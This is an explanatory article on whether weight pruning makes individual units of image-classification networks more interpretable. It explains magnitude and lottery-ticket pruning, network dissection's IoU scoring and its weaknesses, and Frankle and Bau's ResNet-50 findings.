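# Does weight pruning make individual network units more interpretable?

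## What is being asked, and why might pruning help?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. Weight pruning permanently sets most of these weights to zero after training. Engineers developed it to save storage and energy, and many networks lose little or no accuracy when pruned. Interpretability research instead tries to work out, in terms a person can follow, what the parts of a trained network respond to and how they produce its output.

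If most of a network's weights contribute nothing to accuracy, pruning them might make the network easier to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, notes that researchers often expect this of sparse networks, meaning networks with few nonzero weights. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested the idea directly on single units, the smallest parts of a network that researchers usually try to label.

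### Units, weights and activations

A unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The most common such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. In a fully connected layer, a unit is one neuron and has one activation per input. In a convolutional layer, the kind most common in image networks of the 2010s, a unit is a channel, which applies one small set of weights across the image and produces an activation at every position.

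In a convolutional layer that receives n channels and uses k by k kernels, each filter has n × k × k weights and produces one feature map, the grid of activations of one unit (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*). With 256 input channels and 3 by 3 kernels, a single unit has 2,304 incoming weights.

In an invented example, the input is one greyscale image, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the filter's nine weights are in the rows (−0.9, 0.05, 0.8), (−1.0, −0.1, 1.1) and (−0.8, 0.02, 0.9). Over a patch that is black in the left column, mid-grey in the middle and white on the right, the products of the weights and pixel values add up to 2.785. Over the mirror image they add up to −2.715, which the ReLU turns into 0, and over an even mid-grey patch they add up to 0.035. The unit is active where the image brightens from left to right, so "vertical edge"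 is a fair name for it.

Setting the three small weights in the middle column to zero gives activations of 2.8, 0 and 0.05. This reduces the unit's fan-in, the number of nonzero weights through which it receives input, from nine to six, and the unit's name still fits. Zeroing the right-hand column instead would reduce the unit's activation to zero on all three patches. The effect of pruning on a unit therefore depends on which weights are removed and whether the network then trains further.

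### Naming a unit and understanding a network

A name like "vertical edge" describes which inputs make a unit active, but not how the network computes that activation or what later layers do with it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with seven arguments that certain units of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. Four of the arguments relate images to activations: the researchers synthesise images that excite the unit, collect the photographs that excite it most, draw artificial curves, and rotate photographs to see when the activation fades. The other three concern weights. The researchers identify a procedure for detecting curves in the incoming weights, check that later units for curved shapes, such as circles and spirals, use the detectors, and set all the weights of a replacement by hand, finding that it behaves much like the original.

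A unit can pass the four image tests without anyone examining any weights. But explaining a network's computation requires explaining its circuits. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them, where a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents.

Pruning changes weights directly and affects the responses of units only through those weights. It shortens the list of connections that someone studying a circuit must explain, but it does not necessarily make any unit easier to name. Zhang makes the general point that a model can look simpler at one level of description and no simpler at another.

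### How magnitude pruning works

The standard method comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They train a network normally, remove every connection whose weight is smaller in absolute value than a threshold, and retrain the remaining connections. Each layer's threshold is a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of its weights. They remove small weights because, as in the nine-weight example, a weight near zero adds little to the sum. This rule is rough, since a small weight on a very active input may matter more than a large weight on a barely active one. Wanda, one of the methods Zhang uses, therefore ranks weights by magnitude times input activation.

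Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. When they retrained the network after pruning, accuracy did not begin to fall until about a tenth of the connections remained, compared with about a third without retraining. Repeating the cycle of pruning and retraining increased the reduction on AlexNet from fivefold, with one aggressive cut, to ninefold.

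Pruning multiplies the weights W by a mask m of zeros and ones, giving m ⊙ W, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask stays fixed during retraining, so a removed weight cannot return. Researchers can apply the cut-off within each layer or across the whole network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, prefer the network-wide cut-off for deep networks because layers differ in size. In their VGG-19, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights and the last has 2.35 million, so pruning every layer at the same rate would turn the small layers into bottlenecks.

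### Weight pruning and filter pruning

*Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) calls the removal of individual weights unstructured pruning, and the removal of whole neurons, filters or channels structured pruning. Li and colleagues propose a version of structured pruning that adds up the absolute weights of each filter, then deletes the filters with the smallest sums and the kernels in the next layer that took the deleted feature maps as input. The resulting network is narrower but still dense, so ordinary hardware runs it faster. Weight pruning leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, and may not make the network faster on common hardware until most of the weights are gone.

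Filter pruning deletes units, whereas weight pruning keeps them all. Frankle and Bau point out that a weight-pruned network therefore retains room for as many interpretable units as the original had. A small exception in practice is a unit that loses all its incoming or all its outgoing weights. It remains in the architecture but contributes nothing, and Han and colleagues discard such units.

Counts of interpretable units are easier to compare when the total number of units stays fixed. Suppose a layer has 100 units, 40 of them interpretable. If filter pruning deletes 50 units, including ten interpretable ones, the count falls to 30 but the share rises to 60%, so one could report the result as a loss or a gain. Weight pruning keeps the number of units fixed, so the count and the share move together. Frankle and Bau studied only weight pruning and left filter pruning as an open question,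 since it might behave quite differently.

### Resetting the surviving weights

After a cut the network must train again, and there is a choice about where it starts. Ordinary fine-tuning, as Renda and colleagues define it, continues from the final trained values of the surviving weights, at a small fixed learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights). Lottery-ticket pruning throws those final values away. Frankle and Carbin give the procedure in four steps:

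1. Initialise the network with random weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the fraction of weights with the smallest magnitudes and record the mask m.
4. Reset each surviving weight to the value it had in θ₀, which gives the network m ⊙ θ₀, and train that.

The iterative form, which finds smaller networks, repeats the process from step 3 on the trained network. The name comes from the hypothesis that a dense network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket" in a lottery, whose random starting weights happen to suit it for training. To test this, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting weights. On a small network for handwritten digits with 21% of its weights remaining, the version reset to its original starting weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate.

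Resetting the weights to their initial values fails on deeper networks. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this by rewinding the surviving weights to their values at a point between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, rewinding to epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) produced networks with 80% of their weights removed and no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Because such networks don't start from random weights, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which supersedes that paper, calls them "matching" subnetworks instead of winning tickets.

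The starting point matters for units. Under fine-tuning, a unit that detected vertical edges before the cut begins retraining as a detector of vertical edges, and small steps give it little scope to become anything else. Under resetting or early rewinding, the units are barely formed when retraining begins, and the network has to learn them again through whatever connections survive. Frankle and Bau chose the rewinding method for this reason: it gives a pruned network the chance to learn functions better suited to its smaller size. That makes theirs a fairly generous test of the idea that pruning can improve units. It says less about fine-tuning, which was still the standard practice when Renda and colleagues wrote. (Frankle and Bau describe their method as removing the weights with the highest magnitudes. This must be a slip, since the methods they cite remove the lowest.)

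### What 20% per round amounts to

Lottery-ticket experiments usually remove 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After n rounds, 0.8^n of the weights remain, which is 16.8% after eight rounds and 10.7% after ten. The last column below applies these shares to the 25.5 million parameters that Renda and colleagues give for ResNet-50, assuming all of them can be pruned.

| Rounds | Share remaining | Sparsity | Weights left in ResNet-50 |
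|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.4 million |
| 3 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 13.1 million |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | 8.4 million |
| 8 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 4.3 million |
| 10 | 10.7% | 89.3% | 2.7 million |
| 15 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0.9 million |

Each round removes the same proportion of the remaining weights, so the amount removed falls from a fifth of the original weights in the first round to less than 3% in the tenth. Published shares of remaining weights sometimes differ from the formula by a tenth of a percentage point. Frankle and Carbin report 51.3% and 21.1% for their small digit network where the formula gives 51.2% and 21.0%, because they prune its output layer at half the rate. Some papers give a compression ratio instead. After eight rounds, the network is 5.96 times smaller. The method takes a lot of compute, since each round involves most of a full training run.

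### Units with several meanings

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. Olah and colleagues describe a unit of InceptionV1 that is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Their synthesised images show that it responds to whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than to some subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic units also make circuits harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that a reader cannot examine separately. One obvious way pruning could make units clearer is by turning some polysemantic units into monosemantic ones.

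Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units, with some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity of others. In the paper's smallest demonstration, a toy network must store five features in two dimensions. When the features are present in most inputs, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions then lie 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31 (the cosine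 of the angle), but this interference is tolerable because two features seldom occur together. Features that rarely occur in the data are called "sparse", which is unrelated to how many weights are zero. Superposition may not account for every polysemantic unit. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random initialisation can produce polysemantic units even in a network with more neurons than features.

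### Three hypotheses

Frankle and Bau described three possible relations between pruning and interpretability. To compare them, they counted interpretable units using network dissection, which labels a unit with the concept whose image regions best overlap the regions where the unit is highly active. Below, a unit is called interpretable if this overlap passes the method's threshold.

Their Hypothesis A is that pruning and interpretability are unrelated. Pruning removes what the network does not need for its task, so if the units it does need are the ones that match concepts, pruning should leave them intact. The number of interpretable units would then stay constant as weights are removed, until accuracy drops.

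Hypothesis B is that pruning improves interpretability. The argument is that surplus weights only obscure a simpler underlying function, and removing them exposes the important components. For example, a unit that detects wheels might also receive weak connections that occasionally make it fire for something unrelated. If pruning cuts these connections, the count of interpretable units should rise while accuracy holds. But Frankle and Bau's argument concerns the function of the whole network more than the response of any one unit. Circuits could become simpler without any more units becoming interpretable, so a flat count would be evidence against the unit version of Hypothesis B but not the circuit version.

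According to Hypothesis C, pruning reduces interpretability. A large network has enough capacity to represent many recognisable concepts in a detectable form, but as it loses weights it must use compressed representations that mix those concepts together. The argument resembles Elhage and colleagues' later account of superposition, but it measures capacity in weights rather than dimensions. It predicts that interpretability will start to decline in the early rounds of pruning, well before accuracy does.

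The three predictions differ only while accuracy is intact. Once a network has lost so many weights that it classifies badly, a drop in interpretable units is unsurprising under any of them, so a fall at extreme sparsity cannot by itself support Hypothesis C. The total number of interpretable units can also stay the same while individual units change. Fifty units could lose their labels while fifty others gain one, or a unit that matched "dog" could come to match "grass". To detect such changes, an experimenter has to follow the same units from the dense network into the pruned ones.

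## How does network dissection decide that a unit is interpretable?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the overlap test that Frankle and Bau later used on pruned networks. The count of interpretable units depends on several choices in the method, which limits what we can conclude about pruning from a flat or falling count.

### From activation map to label

The concepts come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which merges five older collections of annotated images. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to the slides for *Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). The concepts are objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat",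 "leg" and "black".

The researchers run every Broden image through the trained network and record each unit's feature map, which they call its activation map. For each unit k, they find the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each map has 14 by 14 positions, which adds up to about 12.4 million per unit across Broden. Each unit in that layer is therefore "highly active" at about 62,000 positions, or about one per image on average.

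Since each unit has its own threshold, scaling a unit's activations by a positive constant does not change its label. This is useful for studying pruning, which may weaken a unit's activations without changing where they are strongest.

An activation map is much coarser than the image, so the researchers enlarge it to the size of the concept labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values. Let M_k(x) be the region of image x where the enlarged map reaches T_k, and L_c(x) the region labelled with concept c. The score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union (IoU):

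IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and both sums run over every image that has at least one label of the same category as c. Because the method adds up pixels across images before dividing, a unit that outlines the dog perfectly in ten images but misses a thousand other dogs gets a low score.

For example, suppose the highly active regions of a hypothetical unit cover 10,000 pixels in total. Dogs cover 40,000 pixels, of which 4,000 lie inside the active regions. The union is 10,000 + 40,000 − 4,000 = 46,000 pixels, so the IoU for "dog" is 4,000 / 46,000, or 0.087. Grass covers 200,000 pixels, of which 5,000 lie inside the active regions, so its IoU is 5,000 / 205,000, or 0.024. Animal muzzles cover 3,000 pixels, of which 900 lie inside, so their IoU is 900 / 12,100, or 0.074. The unit gets the label "dog" because that concept has the highest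 IoU, even though more of the unit's active area lies on grass.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep only the one with the highest score. Frankle and Bau used a threshold of 0.05 for the pruned networks. A unit can't score high on a large concept, because every unit's active region covers only about 0.5% of the pixels. If all 10,000 active pixels of the invented unit lay on grass, its IoU for grass would still be only 0.05. No unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels.

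Scores are often not far above the cut-off. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, the talk slides show a car unit with an IoU of 0.13 and a road unit with 0.15. One of the highest published examples, a train unit in ResNet-152, has an IoU of 0.293.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each rater saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The network was an AlexNet trained on Places205, which has 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units detect. The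 extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that raters accepted 75% of the method's object labels in the last convolutional layer but only 39% of its texture labels.

### Counting units and counting concepts

Dissecting a layer gives the number of units that pass the cut-off and the number of distinct concepts those units match. Bau and colleagues call the second number "unique detectors" and use it as their main measure of a layer's interpretability. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, a collection of scene images in 365 categories, 81 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer match an object, but they match only 40 different objects.

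Units 144 and 200 in that layer both match "mountain". If unit 200 stopped matching anything, the number of object detectors would fall from 81 to 80, but the number of distinct objects would stay at 40. If it instead started matching an object that no other unit matched, there would still be 81 detectors, but 41 distinct objects. Pruning could therefore remove duplicates without reducing the range of concepts, or narrow the range without reducing the number of interpretable units. Frankle and Bau's three hypotheses concern the number of interpretable units.

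Comparisons between networks also depend on how detectors are counted. ResNet-152 has the most unique detectors, but its last layer is also very wide. When Zhou and colleagues divide unique detectors by the number of units in the layer, VGG scores higher. They prefer the undivided count because it better reflects the range of concepts, though they acknowledge it may favour large networks. The choice hardly matters for weight pruning, which keeps every unit and so leaves the layer's width unchanged.

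Neither total shows what happens to individual units. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Places365, where it reached almost the same accuracy as a network trained on scenes from the start. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed it. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. The experiment shows how much retraining can change what individual units detect, though in this case the new task encouraged those changes.

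### Can interpretability change while accuracy stays the same?

Bau and colleagues tested whether accurate networks always have interpretable units. If they did, a pruned network that kept its accuracy would also keep its interpretable units. The test mixed the units of a layer together. At each position of an image, the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet produces a list of 256 activations, one per unit. They multiplied this list by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates it in 256-dimensional space, so each new "unit" is a random mixture of all the old ones.

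For example, suppose unit a detects dogs and unit b detects cars. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The first mixture is active for both dogs and cars, so it matches either concept less well. But the rotation loses no information, because the opposite rotation recovers a and b exactly. In general, if the later layers apply a function g to the layer's output f(x), they can be changed to take the rotated output r = Qf(x) and compute g(Qᵀr), which gives the same result for every image.

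A complete rotation reduced the layer's number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the angle. This contradicted the claim, which Bau and colleagues trace to Szegedy and colleagues, that single units are no easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Still, the completely rotated layer had some unique detectors, so even random mixtures match some concepts.

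The rotated network matches the original because the researchers built the opposite rotation into it. To test whether upper layers could learn to use rotated activations without this help, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper layers from new random weights, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. The network's accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, and it reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so the upper layers could learn to use mixed units almost equally well.

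Ordinary training choices also affect the units. The table compares variants of AlexNet, all measured at the last convolutional layer.

| Change | Accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Complete random rotation | Same by construction | 80% fewer distinct concepts |
| New random starting weights | Nearly the same, about 50.0% | Similar numbers |
| No dropout | 49.2%, against 50.0% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
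| Batch normalisation | 50.5%, against 50.0% | Considerably fewer |
| 768 units instead of 256, new output stage | About 0.5 points lower | Many more units and distinct concepts |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the units, with an effect like that of their random rotation, but they did not test this explanation. Batch normalisation does not rule out interpretable units, since ResNet-152 uses it throughout and has the largest number of unique detectors of any network in the comparison. In the repeated runs, new starting weights alone made little difference, which helps to show that the drop in AlexNet was not chance.

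The experiment on width is harder to interpret. When Bau and colleagues tripled the number of units, they also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and connected each unit's average activation directly to the output. The new output stage may account for some of the extra detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few distinct concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that either AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or separating more would not help it classify scenes. This result is more relevant to filter pruning than to weight pruning.

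An AlexNet with random weights came last in both of the paper's rankings, which compared 14 networks that differed in architecture and training data and 15 that differed in training task. In a network trained on Places205, detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. The matches therefore come largely from learning, though accuracy alone does not determine how many there are.

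### The 2020 revision

Broden limits the method to images that people have already labelled. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaces these labels with the output of a segmentation network, a model trained to mark which pixels belong to which concept. Researchers can then dissect a network with any images, including its own validation images. The revised method covers 1,825 concepts, mostly object parts, but drops Broden's scenes and textures. It also raises the share of positions that count as highly active from 0.5% to 1%.

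The new labels also contain errors, since the segmentation network that produces them has an average IoU with human labels of only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts. A unit's score may therefore fall because it disagrees with a wrong label, or rise because it matches one. With this method the researchers found units that matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer.

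A matching label doesn't show that the network uses the unit for anything. In the 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues set units' outputs to zero without retraining or otherwise changing the network. They then measured how accurately it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four reduced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. When the researchers kept those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

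A unit can be essential for one class but barely affect average accuracy across all classes. For example, switching off the 20 ski-resort units reduced accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. This helps explain an earlier finding, described in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. That finding had made some researchers doubt that such units mattered.

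In the ski-resort test, the researchers selected units by importance and then looked up their labels. They did the reverse with an image generator trained on photographs of churches, selecting the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree" and switching them off. The area of trees in the generated pictures fell by 53.3%, while other objects such as buildings stayed the same. This is more direct evidence for the labels, although it comes from a different kind of network.

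In the scene classifier, units that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores. This gives some support to Hypothesis A's assumption that the units a network needs are the ones that match concepts. But the result is a correlation in one unpruned network, and switching off a whole unit is a much cruder change than removing some of its weights.

### How good is the measure?

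The cut-off of 0.04 is arbitrary. Bau and colleagues reply that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. This is less reassuring for successive rounds of pruning, where the differences may be small, than for networks as different as AlexNet and ResNet-152. If ten units fall from 0.042 to 0.038, the count drops by ten, but if a unit falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the count stays the same. Reporting the scores as well as the count would reveal such changes.

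A unit can also pass with very little overlap. When a concept and a unit's active regions cover the same number of pixels, sharing 8% of their area is enough to reach an IoU of 0.04. The label is the best match among more than a thousand candidates, so even a poorly matched unit has many chances to pass. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) advise scoring a label on different images from those used to choose it.

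Network dissection finds only the concepts on its list. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. The method might also miss a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools, because the unit would respond to only a small part of the area labelled "chair". And because the method scores units one at a time, it can miss a concept that a network spreads over several units, as it would under superposition. A fall in the number of interpretable units after pruning could therefore mean that some units now detect concepts outside the list. CLIP-Dissect, a later method, makes the fixed list less of a problem by accepting any list of words without pixel labels.

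The method also ignores everything below the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of positions that count as highly active from 0.25% to 4%. With a looser threshold, more units received general labels such as colours. For example, one unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both became units for "brown". The researchers chose a tight threshold because it reveals the more specific concepts. This is reasonable for finding what activates a unit most strongly, but the label describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activity.

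Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, make a stronger criticism. They took units of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had identified as object detectors, and tested how well each unit's activation indicated whether an image contained its object. The units missed many images that contained the object and were often active for images that did not. The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues offers a partial counterexample. One VGG-16 unit had an IoU of only 0.09 for "airplane", yet a threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups). That is a good result for a single unit, but it is one chosen example. Gale and colleagues are right that passing the IoU threshold of 0.04 is not enough to call a unit a "detector".

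For the pruning question, the method's most serious weakness is that it can count a polysemantic unit as interpretable, because it keeps only the best label for each unit. Bau and colleagues show two examples in GoogLeNet (which Olah and colleagues call InceptionV1). Unit 225 in one layer responds to both horses and dogs but is labelled a dog detector, with an IoU of 0.152. Unit 759 in the same layer responds to both white ellipsoids and jets but is labelled an aeroplane detector, with an IoU of 0.144.

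Hypothesis B predicts that pruning could remove this kind of extra meaning, but the number of interpretable units might not change as a result. Suppose the invented dog unit above also responds to cars, and pruning removes this response. The method would set a new threshold so that the unit was again highly active at 0.5% of positions, and more of these positions would fall on dogs. If the overlap doubled to 8,000 pixels, the IoU would rise from 0.087 to 0.19. The unit would be much more specific to dogs, but the number of interpretable units would stay the same because this one was already counted.

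Oikarinen and colleagues recently tested 18 measures for judging unit labels, including IoU, by deliberately corrupting correct labels. In one test they removed a random half of a concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the other they added random labels until the concept was twice as common, which imitates one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. IoU did so for 93.6% of neurons when labels were missing and 99.8% when there were extra ones, averaged over several vision and language settings. It was one of five measures to pass.

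A popular alternative, checking whether a unit's most active images contain the concept, did worse. It never exposed a label that was too broad. For example, a unit that responds only to dogs and cats passes perfectly as an "animal" unit. The 2017 human check has the same limitation because raters saw only the most active patches. Their approval supports the labels, but it cannot show whether a unit stays inactive on other images that contain the concept.

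Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how reliably each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct label they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, IoU scored 0.81 and ordinary correlation between activation and concept scored 0.88. The researchers attribute IoU's lower score mainly to the activation threshold, which turns a range of activations into a yes or no. Both experiments support IoU as a way to choose between labels for a given unit, but they do not test whether 0.04, or any other cut-off, separates units that a person would understand from units that a person would not.

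## What happened to the units of ResNet-50 as its weights were removed?

In a short paper at a 2019 workshop on debugging machine-learning models, Frankle and Bau reported that the number of interpretable units in ResNet-50 stayed roughly constant as they removed weights, and began to fall only when accuracy did. They took this as support for Hypothesis A, that pruning and interpretability are unrelated.

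### The networks and the units

Frankle and Bau trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each from different random starting weights, and pruned them in rounds. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. Their graphs end after sixteen rounds, when 2.8% of the weights remain, or about 0.7 million of the original 25.5 million.

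Frankle and Bau took the procedure from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), the first version of *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. In that paper, the procedure resets the remaining weights to their values at epoch 6 of 90, and the unpruned network classifies 76.14% of images correctly. One training run takes nearly a day on eight cores of Google's machine-learning processors. Pruning three networks over sixteen rounds takes about 50 runs, which may be why they used only three networks.

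This procedure removes the weights with the lowest magnitudes, which confirms that "highest" in Frankle and Bau's description is a slip. Frankle and Bau also describe choosing the weights to remove at the end of training, whereas Frankle and colleagues chose them halfway through, at epoch 45, to save time.

Pruning in rounds takes a lot of computation, but it preserves accuracy until more weights are removed, so the three hypotheses can be compared at more levels of pruning. When Frankle and colleagues removed 90% of the weights in a single step, the best resetting points gave 73% to 74% accuracy, while new random starting weights gave 69.3%. Networks that lost 89% of their weights in rounds stayed within one percentage point of the original network's accuracy.

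Frankle and Bau dissected 2,048 units near the end of each network, where they expected to find high-level concepts such as objects and scenes. For ResNet-50, they describe these units as being in the "final four layers" in the text but in the "fourth group of layers" in a caption. The caption is probably right, because ResNet-50 has four main groups of layers and the last one outputs 2,048 channels. They counted a unit as interpretable if its IoU with a Broden concept was above 0.05.

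### Accuracy and the two counts

The pruned network matched the unpruned network's accuracy with as few as 16.8% of the weights remaining. With 10% remaining, accuracy was about one percentage point lower, and it fell more steeply with further pruning. Frankle and colleagues put the first loss of accuracy one pruning round earlier, reporting full accuracy only down to 21% of the weights.

In all three networks, pruning down to 16.8% of the weights did not reduce the number of interpretable units or the number of distinct concepts they matched. Both counts declined gradually with further pruning.

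| Share remaining | Accuracy | Interpretable units and distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8% or more | Same as unpruned | Same as unpruned |
| About 10% | About one point lower | Slightly lower |
| Below 10%, down to 2.8% | Falls more steeply | Continue to decline |

Frankle and Bau graphed the counts but did not give exact numbers. The marks on the graphs run from 800 to 1,100 for interpretable units and from 150 to 225 for distinct concepts. So roughly 40% to 55% of the 2,048 units passed the test, with about five units for each concept. Even these rough figures rule out a large effect. Pruning did not make most of the uninterpretable units interpretable, and it had not eliminated the interpretable ones when only 2.8% of the weights remained.

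According to the paper's abstract, the networks keep the same number of interpretable units and concepts until more than 90% of the weights are removed. The results section places the start of the decline earlier, at 83.2% removed (16.8% remaining), but adds that interpretability "barely suffers" until more than 90% are gone. Going from 83.2% to 90% means removing two-fifths of the remaining weights. The safer summary is that the counts held until 83% of the weights were gone and then fell slowly.

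This result counts against both of the other hypotheses. Through eight rounds, Frankle and Bau saw neither the rise that Hypothesis B predicts nor the early decline that Hypothesis C predicts. Interpretable units and accuracy appear to decline together, but a short gap between the two declines would not show, because the networks go from 16.8% of their weights to 13.4% in a single round.

### Which concepts disappeared first

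Frankle and Bau sorted the distinct concepts in one of the three networks into Broden's six categories. The numbers of scenes and objects fluctuated most during pruning, and these concepts were also the most likely to disappear at extreme sparsity. Lower-level concepts, such as colours and textures, were steadier.

Frankle and Bau suggest that the network may become less accurate because it fails to learn as many high-level concepts. This is plausible, since ImageNet tests object recognition. But a network with too few weights might lose both its object detectors and its accuracy without one loss causing the other. One could test the suggestion by checking whether the classes that lost the most accuracy were those whose related concepts had disappeared. Frankle and Bau did not break down accuracy by class.

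Some of the difference between categories may come from Broden. Zhou and colleagues report that it has labels for 584 objects and 468 scenes, but only 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The number of matched colours therefore cannot fall by more than 11, while the number of matched objects can fall by dozens. Scene labels also have far fewer examples, with an average of 38 images each, compared with 59,250 for each colour. Because a scene unit's IoU depends on so few images, a small change in the unit could move its IoU across the cut-off.

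The measure also makes concepts that few units match seem more sensitive to pruning. A concept disappears from the count when its last unit fails the test, so a scene that only one unit matches is more likely to disappear than a colour that ten units match. For this reason, and because the breakdown comes from a single network, it is weak evidence that pruning affects high-level concepts first.

### Did the same units stay interpretable?

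Weight pruning leaves every unit in place, so Frankle and Bau could compare each unit in a pruned network with the same unit before pruning. They measured what share of the originally interpretable units stayed interpretable and, of those, what share still matched the same concept.

As more weights were removed, a smaller share of the originally interpretable units stayed interpretable, and a smaller share of those kept their original concept. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those had kept their concept. So about 56% (0.8 × 0.7) of the originally interpretable units kept their concept, and the other 44% either failed the interpretability test or matched a different concept.

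The table applies these shares to an invented network in which the number of interpretable units falls from 1,000 to 950.

| Before pruning | With 89% of weights removed | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Interpretable, same concept | 560 |
| Interpretable | Interpretable, different concept | 240 |
| Interpretable | Not interpretable | 200 |
| Not interpretable | Interpretable | 150 |
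| Not interpretable | Not interpretable | 898 |

The total falls by only 50, but 590 units, more than a quarter of the layer, have gained, lost or changed a concept. Many individual units could therefore have changed in the experiment even though the totals stayed nearly flat.

Still, units stayed interpretable and matched the same concepts far more often than they would by chance. If the 950 units that were interpretable after pruning and retraining were a random selection from the 2,048, they would include only about 46% of the originally interpretable units, but Frankle and Bau found nearly 80%. A unit would be even less likely to match the same concept by chance, since the networks' units matched about 200 different concepts.

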